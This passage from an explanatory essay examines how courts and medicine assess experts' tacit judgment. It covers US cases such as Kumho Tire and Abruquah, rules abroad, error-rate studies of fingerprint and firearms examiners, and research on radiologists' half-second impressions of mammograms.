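Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the majority had dismissed the studies one at a time, although the experts had weighed them together, as scientists often do. His objection matters for tacit judgment because much of an expert's skill may lie in combining signs that prove little individually. An appeals court accepted this way of reasoning in a 2011 case about benzene and a rare leukaemia. It acknowledged that the last step, putting the evidence together, required professional judgment, but did not think this made the method unscientific.

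### The tire analyst

*Daubert* and *Joiner* both concerned scientific testimony, and lower courts disagreed about how to treat experts who relied on practical experience. The case that settled the question began in July 1993, when a tire blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan and the van overturned, killing one passenger and injuring others. The family sued the manufacturer, Kumho Tire. Their expert was Dennis Carlson, a mechanical engineer who had worked at Michelin for ten years.

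Carlson had to show that a defect had made the tread separate from the body of the tire, and he tried to do so by ruling out other causes. An overloaded or underinflated tire flexes and heats up, which can break the bond between its layers. Carlson looked for four signs of such abuse: more wear on the tread's shoulders than at its centre, a groove where the tire presses against the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks on the wheel's rim. If he found fewer than two of these, and no sign of a less common cause, he concluded that the tire was defective.

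The Carmichaels' tire was made in 1988, parts of its tread were bald, and it had two badly repaired punctures. It also showed all four signs of abuse to some degree, but Carlson considered none of them significant. His conclusion therefore depended on his own judgment of how much wear was too much. When lawyers asked how he could tell an abused tire from one that merely looked abused, he repeatedly answered that his analysis was subjective. He could not say whether the tire had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had formed his initial opinion from photographs and first inspected the tire on the morning he gave sworn evidence.

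The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony and, since the family had no other evidence of a defect, ruled for the manufacturer. An appeals court reversed the decision because it thought *Daubert* did not cover opinions based on skill or experience. It gave the example of a mechanic who can recognise abnormal wear on a spark plug without knowing the physics. Waxman, Hunger and colleagues replied in the US government's brief to the Supreme Court, *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*, that a judge could still check such a mechanic's conclusions against industry tests and repair manuals.

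In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a judge's duty to check reliability extends to every kind of expert. Rule 702 does not distinguish between "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge," and the Court saw no clear line between them. It let judges use the *Daubert* factors where these are reasonable measures of reliability, and other measures where they are not.

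Eight of the nine justices also upheld the exclusion of Carlson. Justice Stevens would have left that question to the appeals court. The eight accepted that experts can often identify abuse by looking at a tire and touching it, but doubted that Carlson could do so with a tire this old and worn. They questioned how he could interpret tiny differences in shoulder wear when he could not tell whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000. They found no evidence that anyone else in the industry used his two-sign test. Carlson had also said that he would ideally look at many similar tires to judge an unusual groove, but he had not done so.

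Someone who is bad at estimating mileage may still be good at spotting abuse, so the point about mileage is only suggestive. It is more damaging that Carlson did not know, as Waxman and colleagues noted, whether his earlier analyses of failed tires had been right. He had years of practice but lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. Nobody had tested him or his method in any way. Denbeaux and Risinger suggest finding out more directly whether the skill exists, by running tires on machines until they fail and looking for marks that distinguish the defective ones. If Carlson had then sorted the failed tires without knowing their histories, a court could have counted his errors.

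Carlson's stated reasons had also changed. In a signed report before he gave evidence, he had ruled out abuse solely because the marks on the rim were normal, without mentioning a two-sign test. He may have left the test out to keep the report short, or he may have reached his conclusion first and worked out the justification later.

### The perfume tester

*Kumho Tire* briefly mentions a very different witness, "a perfume tester able to distinguish among 140 odors at a sniff". Her expertise comes purely from experience, and she probably could not explain how she does it. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that it would sometimes be useful to ask whether others in her field would accept her kind of preparation, but it did not suggest asking how she identifies a smell. She would also have to meet the Court's standard for every expert, which is to be as rigorous in court as people in the field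 are in their ordinary work.

Her answers are easier to check than Carlson's. Anyone can hand her a paper strip, ask what is on it and look at the label on the bottle. Carlson could not look up whether a blown tire had left the factory with a defect.

However, the justices' example assumes that the tester can tell 140 odours apart, whereas a judge would need to find out whether a witness who claims this skill has it. Asking about preparation will not settle this, because a fraud or a deluded person can prepare in the approved way. The justices saw a similar problem with general acceptance, which they said does not help to show reliability when the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology.

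### What Rule 702 now requires

In 2000 the rulemakers wrote these decisions into Rule 702. An expert's testimony must now rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. The committee note, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, says that experience alone can be enough, and that in some fields it is the main basis for reliable testimony. But a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how the witness has reliably applied it to the facts. The judge may not just take the expert's word for it, and the more subjective and controversial the inquiry, the more likely the judge should be to exclude the testimony.

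The note cites the perfume tester in support, although it requires more of her than *Kumho Tire* did. The National Academies chapter gives a hypothetical explanation from her, "I know it when I smell it and I smell it a lot", and interprets *Kumho Tire* as implying that this would not be enough.

Judges expect more explanation in some cases than in others. In the note's example, a police officer interprets code words in a drug deal. The officer's principle is that dealers use code to hide what they are doing, and the method is to apply long experience to the conversation. This explains almost nothing about how the officer worked out a particular word, yet under the note the testimony is admissible if the method is reliable. Courts have been stricter when officers interpret words they had never met before the investigation. In a 2020 case, *United States v. Rodriguez*, an appeals court held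 that a trial judge should not have admitted such interpretations, because the officers had generally not explained how they reached them. The same court also faulted the admission of an officer's opinion that a drug cartel would almost certainly not use a courier who had been forced into the job, because nobody had shown how the officer's experience could support such certainty.

In these cases the courts wanted reasons that a judge could assess and an opposing lawyer could attack, but they had no way to check whether those reasons had produced the opinion. The experiments on confabulation suggest that this is a serious weakness. A witness who sincerely gives a plausible but false account of how she reached her opinion may satisfy the note, while an equally skilled witness who admits she doesn't know how she reached hers may fail.

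Since another amendment in 2023, Rule 702 has stated that the side calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every condition. This had been the standard since *Daubert*, but many judges had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. Juries can still weigh lesser flaws, such as when an expert has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has missed one study. Under the new wording, judges must also check that an expert claims no more than the method can support, so an examiner who compares samples by eye should not claim to be 100% certain. Rulemakers have since drafted a Rule 707, which would apply similar conditions to some evidence produced by machines.

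### Can a track record replace an explanation?

If an expert's judgment is truly tacit, the 2000 note seems to require something she cannot provide. *Daubert and Amended FRE 702*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that many experience-based experts may be unable to show that they applied their experience reliably in a particular case. It does not conclude that courts should simply trust them. A lawyer can hardly cross-examine a perfume tester about what she smelled, and if each side hires a tester and the two disagree, the jury has no way to choose between them.

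Denbeaux and Risinger reply that a witness can earn belief without giving an explanation. They think people may develop reliable practical skills when right and wrong results are usually unmistakable and mistakes bring a penalty that is hard to escape. Cooks, beekeepers and chicken sexers may be suitable witnesses on this ground even if they cannot usefully explain their success. These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Where experts do not get such feedback, only properly designed tests can show that the skill exists. Under their "astrology test", evidence of skill does not count if an astrologer could plausibly offer it too, which rules out long experience and the respect of colleagues.

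A tested record also partly solves the problem of cross-examination. Suppose a perfume tester receives 50 unlabelled strips, each carrying one of 140 perfumes chosen at random. Someone guessing would get fewer than one right on average. If she names 48 correctly, she clearly has the skill, even if she can't explain it. The opposing lawyer can ask about the two she missed, and whether a fresh strip resembles the old coat stain in dispute. A rival tester can take the same test. An assistant can keep either tester from favouring the side that is paying by hiding the disputed sample among others and not telling them which answer would help.

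Federal courts already accept test results as evidence that software is reliable. In a 2021 gun case, an appeals court held that a trial judge should have admitted results from STRmix, a program that estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixed sample. Among other things, the judges relied on tests with laboratory-made mixtures and on a finding that, 99.1% of the time, the program correctly excluded people whose DNA was not there. STRmix is not a tacit expert, since specialists can describe its method, but its performance in tests was still a large part of the judges' reasoning.

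Rule 702 itself requires reliable methods, reliably applied, and does not require a witness to describe her thought process. A good record on closely matching tests is strong evidence that a method is reliable, and hiding the disputed sample among others helps show that the witness applied it properly. She can also use the record to explain why her experience is a sufficient basis for an opinion, as the note requires. But the record does little to explain how experience led her to this particular answer, so a judge who followed the note strictly might still exclude her. A larger problem is that few witnesses have such a record. Denbeaux and Risinger observe that examiners who compare handwriting, bite marks or tool marks seldom learn whether they were right.

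### Scotland, England and Australia

British courts have also long distrusted experts' unsupported opinions, but have tended to give them little weight rather than exclude them. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953), a homeowner claimed that blasting for a new sewer had damaged his house, and the city argued that the court had to accept its explosives expert's evidence because no other expert had contradicted him. The Scottish court disagreed, and Lord President Cooper held that experts must give the court the criteria it needs to test their conclusions and form its own judgment. A scientist's unsupported word, however eminent the scientist, would normally carry little weight because nobody could test it by cross-examination.

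In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case about a home carer who slipped on an icy path, the UK Supreme Court called an expert's unsupported assertion worthless. It listed four considerations for admitting expert evidence: whether the evidence will help the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience underlies the evidence. The carer's safety expert satisfied all four. The judges did not require an explanation for personal observation or sensation. This exception might help a perfume tester if a court treated her identification as a report of what she smelled. English courts have also drawn on *Kennedy*. In criminal cases, they have an official list of factors for assessing the reliability of expert evidence, adopted in 2014 after the government declined to enact the Law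 Commission's proposal for a fuller test.

Under the Australian Evidence Act that applies in federal courts and several states, an expert witness must have specialised knowledge from "training, study or experience" and must base the opinion wholly or substantially on it. In *Makita v Sprowles* (2001), a worker had fallen on stairs that an expert considered slippery. Justice Heydon's influential judgment required experts to explain how they reached their opinion by applying their specialised knowledge to the facts. The American committee had asked for something very similar a year earlier.

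In *Dasreef v Hawchar* (2011), the High Court of Australia left more room for tacit judgment than the American note does. The case concerned a stonemason with a lung disease caused by silica dust. An engineer and chemist had estimated how much dust the man breathed in, and the court held the estimate inadmissible because nobody had shown that it was based on the witness's specialised knowledge. But the majority added that an expert who has described their training and experience will often need to say little more, as when a medical specialist offers a diagnosis within their own field. This approach does, however, rely heavily on the specialist's credentials.

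### How strictly judges apply the tests

The 2000 committee note reports that judges rarely reject expert testimony. Most evidence on who loses when they do comes from older studies. In 2001, RAND Corporation researchers published an analysis of 399 challenges to expert evidence in federal civil cases between 1980 and 1999. According to Denbeaux and Risinger, the researchers found that after *Daubert* more injury claims ended before trial because a judge had excluded the claimant's expert. Half of these exclusions concerned the cause of the injury.

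Denbeaux and Risinger found that *Daubert* had made very little difference in criminal cases, with a few notable exceptions. They collected every federal ruling they could find on challenges to handwriting experts after *Kumho Tire*. In these 21 rulings, judges admitted the testimony in full 11 times, restricted it six times and excluded it four times. The sample is small, Denbeaux and Risinger are longstanding critics of handwriting evidence, and their figures can't be compared directly with RAND's, which measured something else. But the National Academies chapter, written more than 20 years later, also finds that most courts still admit forensic opinions, including on fingerprints and firearms, despite two major scientific reports that questioned such evidence.

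Denbeaux and Risinger would instead ask more of a prosecutor's expert than of a civil claimant's, because a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a claimant needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. They also believe that most judges in the handwriting cases asked too broad a question. *Kumho Tire* required the trial judge to consider whether Carlson could diagnose the particular tire in that case. Similarly, an examiner who can spot a clumsy forged signature may not be able to tell who wrote a few block capitals. Only two of the 13 trial judges in their collection came close to identifying the specific task and looking for evidence that examiners could do it, and both excluded the testimony.

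## What happened when forensic examiners were tested?

Before 2011, judges had almost no data on how often fingerprint examiners were wrong. The first large test of their accuracy appeared that year, about a century after American courts began accepting fingerprint evidence. A comparable test of examiners who compare bullets came later, and courts still disagree about what its results mean.

### How an examiner identifies a fingerprint

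Examiners call a print left at a crime scene a latent, and a print taken from a known person an exemplar. Latents are often small, smudged or distorted. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual method, ACE-V, which has four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner first decides whether the latent has enough detail to be worth comparing. She then puts it beside the exemplar and looks for shared features, such as places where a ridge ends or splits in two. Next, she decides that the prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers, or that she cannot tell. Finally, a second examiner repeats the work, usually knowing what the first one decided. US guidelines require this last step only for identifications.

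Unlike many chick sexers, a fingerprint examiner can point to the features she relied on, but she can't say exactly why they were enough to declare a match. American examiners don't have to find a minimum number of matching features. England and Wales required 16 until 2001, but examiners still had to judge whether a blurred mark counted as a feature.

In 1911 an Illinois court upheld a murder conviction based on fingerprints, and other American courts followed. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* reports that some people called the method infallible, or said it had a "zero error rate" in experienced hands. After *Daubert*, defence lawyers began to ask for evidence for these claims. In January 2002 a federal judge in Philadelphia ruled that examiners could not tell a jury that two prints matched, but he reversed the ruling two months later.

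### The Madrid fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. A computer search of the FBI's database produced 20 candidates. An examiner picked out Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues agreed. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that they did not think the prints matched, but agents arrested Mayfield in May. An independent examiner, working for the defence, also said that the print was his. On the same day, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

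The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the two men's prints were unusually similar. Searching a huge database makes such a resemblance a particular danger, because the computer picks out the closest prints it can find. The inspector general also found that the examiners had reasoned backwards. After noticing some real similarities, they began to see details in the blurred latent that were clear only in Mayfield's print. Their belief in the match had therefore helped to produce the list of features they used to justify it.

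The psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues used the case to test how far an examiner's expectations could change a decision. They showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that he had identified as a match in his own casework about five years earlier, but told him that it was the FBI's mistaken match from Madrid. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said that there was too little information, and one kept his original decision. In a second experiment, six examiners each looked again at eight pairs from their past cases. Some pairs came with a misleading detail, such as that the suspect had confessed. Four of the six examiners changed at least one decision. Together they changed six of their 48 decisions, including two on pairs that came with no such detail.

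These experiments were very small, and the first used an unusually strong suggestion. They show that context can change an expert's answer, but not how often it does in ordinary work. They also cast doubt on verification by someone who already knows the first examiner's answer, as happened in the Mayfield case.

In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a report on forensic evidence. It found that ACE-V was too loosely defined to ensure that two examiners would reach the same result. The report was at least as critical of firearms comparison, as Chief Justice Fader recounts in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023). It found that nobody had fully demonstrated that each gun leaves unique and reproducible marks, and that examiners could not say how many similarities they needed for a given level of confidence.

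### Why the president's advisers asked for black-box studies

Scientists can check each step of a forensic method that consists of measurements and fixed rules, but they cannot check a decisive step that takes place in an examiner's head. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) therefore held that the validity of methods that rely on such a step "can only be established through multiple independent black box studies", which simply count errors. A method had to be accurate and give consistent results when the same examiner repeated a comparison or a different examiner made it. PCAST also wanted the rate of false matches to be below 5%, and perhaps much lower.

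The Justice Department objected in 2021 that no single type of experiment is essential. That is true for many questions about fingerprints and guns, such as whether two barrels made one after the other leave different marks. But when a judgment follows no written rule, it is harder to see how to measure its error rate without testing the examiners who make it.

### How fingerprint examiners scored

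The FBI had already commissioned a study of this kind. According to the National Institute of Justice, an FBI committee set up in response to the Madrid error recommended it five years before the results came out. Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Some pairs came from the same finger. To make the others difficult, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent print but came from someone else.

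The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%. They missed true matches much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of pairs from the same finger. Of the 169 examiners, 85% made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65% of participants said they were not aware of having made any since their training. Years of experience had no significant relation to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this, because an examiner who wrongly excludes a suspect rarely hears about it.

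No two examiners made the same false match, and on five of the six pairs a large majority correctly excluded the suspect. Ulery and colleagues concluded that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six errors. In the Madrid case, the second examiner knew the first one's answer and confirmed a false match.

PCAST concluded from this FBI study and one by the Miami-Dade police that fingerprint comparison was valid, but thought jurors would expect fewer errors than the studies had found. It calculated that, allowing for chance and excluding inconclusive answers, the false match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI study and 1 in 18 based on the Miami-Dade study. Many of the Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical, but clerical errors can also lead to wrongful convictions.

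About seven months after the first test, 72 of the examiners judged 25 of their pairs again, without being told they had seen them before. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) reports that the examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive". Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had found easy or moderately hard, but only 69% of those they had found difficult. They repeated none of the four false matches the researchers retested, and 30% of the wrong exclusions.

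Some of the reversals in Dror's experiments may have had nothing to do with context, because examiners sometimes change their minds even when nobody has misled them. But if examiners normally reverse or withdraw about one identification in ten, four changes out of five is far more than we would expect from ordinary inconsistency.

The FBI's newest study tested whether larger databases had made false matches more common. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes how researchers in 2022 assigned each of 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different people, without revealing the proportions. The examiners gave a false match in 0.2% of their responses to prints from different people and a wrong exclusion in 4.2% of their responses to prints from the same finger. The rate of false matches had not clearly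 risen. One examiner made most of the false matches, and again no two examiners made the same one.

### Guns, and the answer "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners work in a similar way. They fire test bullets from a suspect's gun and compare them under a microscope with bullets from the crime scene. Some marks are shared by every gun of a model, and others by guns made at about the same time with the same tools. Examiners look for marks unique to one gun, but there is no published standard for telling these from marks shared by a production batch.

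The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) tells its members to declare a match when two sets of marks agree more closely than any they have seen from different guns, and the agreement is consistent with marks from the same gun. Egan (2025) explains in the Oregon decision *State v. Adams* that each examiner relies on their own memory of the closest non-match they have seen. The researchers who ran the largest firearms study wrote that examiners set this threshold "unconsciously" and anew for each examination.

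Early tests of firearms examiners produced almost perfect scores. In one, 697 examiners tried to match bullets to ten pistol barrels made one after the other. They matched 10,447 of the 10,455 bullets correctly and could not place the other eight. But the examiners knew that every bullet came from one of the ten barrels, so they could use a process of elimination. The test is good evidence that barrels leave distinctive marks, but much weaker evidence that examiners will notice when the right gun is missing.

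The Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran two studies without this flaw. In the second, completed in 2020, 173 examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases had come from the same gun. Of 2,842 sets of bullets from different guns, they wrongly matched 20, correctly ruled out a match in 961 and called 1,861 inconclusive. Of 1,405 sets from the same gun, they correctly matched 1,076, wrongly ruled out a match in 41 and called 288 inconclusive. The error rate depends heavily on how one counts the inconclusive answers.

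| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Errors, different guns | Errors, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in the total, but not as an error | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Left out altogether | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Counted as an error | 1,881 of 2,842 (66.2%) | 329 of 1,405 (23.4%) |

The laboratory used the first method. David Faigman, a law professor who testified for the defence in *Abruquah*, argued for the last one. He said that the researchers knew the right answer for every set, and that "I don't know" is a wrong answer on any other test. He calculated an overall error rate of 53% for bullets and compared it to flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair to the examiners, because someone flipping a coin would declare a match for about half the bullets from different guns, and the examiners did so for fewer than one in a hundred. Some bullets also carry too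 few marks for anyone to judge.

Justice Gould, dissenting in the same case, preferred to leave out inconclusive answers. He pointed out that PCAST had also recommended this, because prosecutors normally use an examiner's evidence when it is conclusive. All the rates in the middle row are below PCAST's limit of 5%.

It is more useful for a juror to know how much a declared match should change the odds that the bullet came from the gun. Examiners declared a match for 76.6% of the sets from the same gun and 0.7% of the sets from different guns, so a match was about 109 times as common when the bullets came from the same gun. This figure does not depend on whether an inconclusive answer counts as a mistake. Inconclusive answers were about three times as common when the bullets came from different guns, so a juror who treats one as neutral, or as a near-match, may be mistaken.

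All of this assumes examiners are as cautious in real cases as they were in the study. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in casework. Suppose pressure from a detective led them to declare a match in one in twenty of the different-gun comparisons they called inconclusive in the study. The false match rate would rise from 0.7% to about 4%, and an identification would be much weaker evidence.

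Fingerprint error rates depend less than bullet error rates on how inconclusive answers are counted. In the 2022 study, examiners called 12.9% of pairs from different people inconclusive. Counting those answers as errors would raise the error rate for these pairs from 0.2% to about 13%, compared with 66% for bullets. Leaving out both the inconclusive answers and the prints that examiners judged unusable would instead raise it to only about 0.3%.

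### *Abruquah* and later rulings

Kobina Abruquah was convicted of murdering his roommate in 2012. A police examiner, Scott McVeigh, testified that four bullets and a fragment from the scene had been fired from Abruquah's Taurus revolver. On cross-examination, he could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had ever relied on, or say whether it might have been as low as two. In June 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4–3 that McVeigh should not have given this opinion without qualification, and ordered a new trial.

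Fader, writing for the majority, did not object to McVeigh's use of subjective judgment. He accepted that examiners seldom made false matches in studies, and called this the best evidence in their favour. But he questioned whether the studies reflected casework. In the Ames study, examiners who saw the same bullets again put them in the same category 79% of the time when they came from the same gun and 65% when they did not. A different examiner chose the same category as the first 68% and 31% of the time, respectively. Yet the state's expert, James Hamby, could not recall a second examiner ever disagreeing with the first in nearly 50 years of casework. Hamby took this as a sign of reliability. Fader thought it suggested that casework differed from the studies, and noted that the second examiner in casework knew the first one's conclusion.

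The type of gun mattered too. Examiners identified 89.7% of the matching bullets from Beretta pistols, but only 56.6% of those from Rugers. There was little evidence about what the rate would be for a Taurus revolver.

Gould replied that the consistency figures included switches between three grades of "inconclusive", which matter little to a defendant. Examiners repeated 89.6% of their correct identifications, almost the same share as in the fingerprint study. He is right that this number is more relevant, but it does not show whether examiners are as cautious at work as they are in tests, and the majority's case rests mainly on that question. AFTE also disputed the ruling and endorsed Gould's analysis of the error rates.

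Maryland examiners may still say that marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun. According to *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony* (2023), Maryland's was the first state supreme court to require examiners to qualify their testimony, but it did not say how they should word it. "Consistent with" is safer than "fired from", but less informative, because it could describe a bullet that the examiner would have called a match or one with only a few vague similarities.

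In May 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals went further than Maryland, holding that prosecutors had not shown the AFTE method to be scientifically valid. Judge Egan accepted that many examiners match bullets and cartridge cases to guns more often than chance would allow. But he objected that each applies "subjective, unarticulated standards", so nobody else can repeat the method, even if they get the same answer. On that reasoning, a good score in a black-box study might never be enough to make a tacit judgment scientific. The ruling covers only evidence presented as science, however, and Oregon law also allows some testimony based openly on training and experience. The Court of Appeals of Oregon (2025) has since reversed another conviction on the same ground, while noting that the state's supreme court had agreed to review the first decision.

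In October 2025, by contrast, a federal judge in Florida allowed an examiner to testify to a potential match in a murder trial (Mealey's, 2025). Colorado's highest court agreed in February 2026 to consider whether firearm toolmark evidence is admissible (Daley, 2026). Even in Maryland, the ruling helps only defendants whose lawyers raise the issue. The state's supreme court rejected a later challenge because the defence had told the trial judge that its concern was "not with the science" (The Daily Record, 2026).

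### What a black-box study can miss

People who take part in these studies may be better examiners than those who don't. Most of the examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study volunteered, and 83% held a professional certificate. Participants can also leave questions unanswered, a problem that *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines. In the 2022 study, about 9% of the assigned comparisons went unanswered. If examiners had answered the missing pairs from different people and falsely matched 2% of them, the overall false-match rate would have been nearly 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

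Examiners also know they are being tested, so they may concentrate harder than usual, or answer "inconclusive" when they would have given a definite answer in a real case. Gould doubted this, because the Ames researchers kept individual results anonymous and did not tell participants how they would score inconclusive answers. Anonymity removes one reason to be cautious, but a test still lacks the pressure of a real case, such as a detective waiting for an answer in a murder investigation.

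Researchers often choose difficult pairs and leave out the second examiner who would check the first one's work, which could make the error rate higher than in casework. They also leave out pressure from investigators and details about the suspect, which could make it lower. Even with a realistic mixture of prints, the average error rate may be a poor guide to the risk of error on a particular print. In the 2011 study, the six false matches involved five latents. Four of those latents came from galvanised metal, a surface that often produced prints with light and dark reversed, though only 18% of the latents in pairs from different people came from that surface.

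An average error rate is even less informative about a particular examiner. In the first Ames study, five people made 20 of the 22 false matches. The Court of Appeals of Oregon counted the variation between examiners as a reason to exclude firearms evidence. Each witness could be tested individually, but measuring a rare error takes many tests. Participants in the 2011 study saw an average of 33 pairs from different fingers. An examiner who made no false matches on 33 pairs could still have a false-match rate of almost 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1%, she would need to judge about 300 such pairs without a mistake.

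### Tests that examiners do not recognise

Most forensic laboratories regularly give their staff proficiency tests, but these are often easy, and examiners know they are being tested. McVeigh testified that he knew of nobody in his laboratory who had ever failed one. Since 2015, quality-control staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent laboratory in Texas, have made up cases, including the evidence and paperwork, and mixed them in with real ones. An examiner who receives one will probably treat it like any other case, so the results reflect how the laboratory normally works, including its checks by a second examiner.

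CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises results for 373 test fingerprints. Examiners made no false matches, but they declared that 41% of the prints had no match when the right person was in the database. Most of these misses apparently happened because the computer search left the right person off its list of candidates. When the list included the right person, examiners overlooked them only twice. Good-quality prints were more than twice as likely as the worst ones to lead to a correct conclusion. A court could use results like these to ask how accurate examiners are on prints similar in quality to the one in the case, instead of relying on one average for the whole profession.

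Houston has also tested its firearms examiners this way. Maddisen Neuman and colleagues reported in 2022 that the examiners made no false matches or wrong exclusions in 51 made-up cases. They answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Since they did not know they were being scored, this is some evidence against the suspicion that examiners use "inconclusive" only to protect their scores. The Maryland judges did not consider this study because the trial court had never seen it.

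One laboratory's results don't show how others perform, particularly when that laboratory has chosen to test itself more strictly than most. The sample is also small. Even if a false match had been possible on all 373 fingerprints, a record of no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%, several times the rate in the FBI's studies. A laboratory can keep adding cases, however, and over the years build a record for each examiner under normal working conditions. This is harder where examiners deal directly with detectives, who would have to help conceal the tests, and where the evidence is physical objects that someone must fabricate convincingly.

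## How does medicine rely on a doctor's trained eye?

Doctors learn whether they were right far more often than fingerprint examiners do. When a radiologist calls a woman back after a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, a biopsy can show within weeks whether she has cancer. A cancer that the radiologist misses is often found within a few years. Hospitals therefore hold large collections of old cases with known outcomes. Researchers have used them to test doctors' judgments, including first impressions that the doctors can barely put into words.

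### What a radiologist sees in half a second

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looked bad before they had found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested whether such impressions mean anything in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. They showed 49 breast specialists each mammogram for half a second, then replaced it with a blank outline of the breasts. The specialists clicked where an abnormality seemed most likely and rated how abnormal the case looked. The cancers were subtle, and the researchers left out any that show up as bright white specks.

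When the radiologists saw both breasts of the same woman, their d′ averaged 1.14. With a neutral threshold, that means catching about 72% of the cancers and clearing about 72% of the healthy women. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) cites a much higher d′ of 1.9 for normal reading, in which radiologists can look for as long as they like. That is equivalent to about 83% on both counts. Students without medical training did no better than chance, even with unlimited time.

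The radiologists could not say where the cancer was. They clicked on the right area 21% of the time, compared with 18% for random clicks. They also did better than chance when the image contained no tumour. When they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, they could tell it from the breast of a healthy woman with a d′ of about 0.6. They had a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40 even when they saw only a tumour-free patch about an eighth the size of a breast.

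The radiologists must therefore have been responding to something spread through the tissue. It is probably fine texture, because blurring the images lowered d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing the coarse detail made little difference. Their ratings had almost no correlation with breast density, a known risk factor for cancer, so density probably does not explain them. The cue may soon be identified, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that software can predict these reactions from measurable features of the whole image.

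In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether radiologists could get an impression of cancer before any tumour was visible. They showed 23 readers in Australia and New Zealand 200 images for half a second each. There were five kinds of image, with 40 of each. One kind came from women who stayed healthy, and the researchers measured how well the readers could distinguish the other four kinds from these healthy cases.

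| Image | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 |
| Healthy breast, cancer in the other one | 0.65 |
| Earlier mammogram, sign visible in hindsight | 0.64 |
| Earlier mammogram, no visible sign | 0.56 |

The bottom row is the most surprising, but the effect is very weak, since guessing would give 0.5. If a screening programme used this impression to pick women for extra checks, and flagged 10% of those who would stay healthy, it would flag only about 14% of those who would develop cancer, on the usual bell-curve assumptions.

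First impressions are also inconsistent. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023) tested 39 readers twice on the same 160 images, about seven weeks apart. For earlier mammograms with no visible sign, the average AUC was 0.54 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical reader's two sets of ratings agreed at only 0.52, and different readers' ratings agreed at 0.31. But when the researchers averaged the ratings of all 39 readers, the two rounds agreed at 0.96. The images evidently contain a real signal that each reader detects only some of the time.

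A radiologist's strong suspicion at first glance was still informative. Among the 20 images that each radiologist found most suspicious, an average of 11 showed cancer and two were normal. Among the 20 least suspicious, five showed cancer and four were normal. A radiologist who finds nothing suspicious at first glance should therefore keep looking.

People can apparently begin to learn this skill without anyone explaining it. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 untrained people nine practice sessions, telling them only which category each image belonged to. Afterwards, 12 of them did better on every kind of mammogram. Kahneman and Klein would expect this where the cues are regular and the feedback is quick.

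Evans and colleagues stress that nobody would base a diagnosis on a half-second glimpse. In ordinary work, a radiologist then searches the image, marks a spot and describes it, and a colleague can look at the same spot. The experiments isolate what a radiologist can judge from the glimpse alone, without being able to point to a spot.

### Gut feelings about sick children

Family doctors see many feverish children and very few with a dangerous infection. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if it was unclear why.

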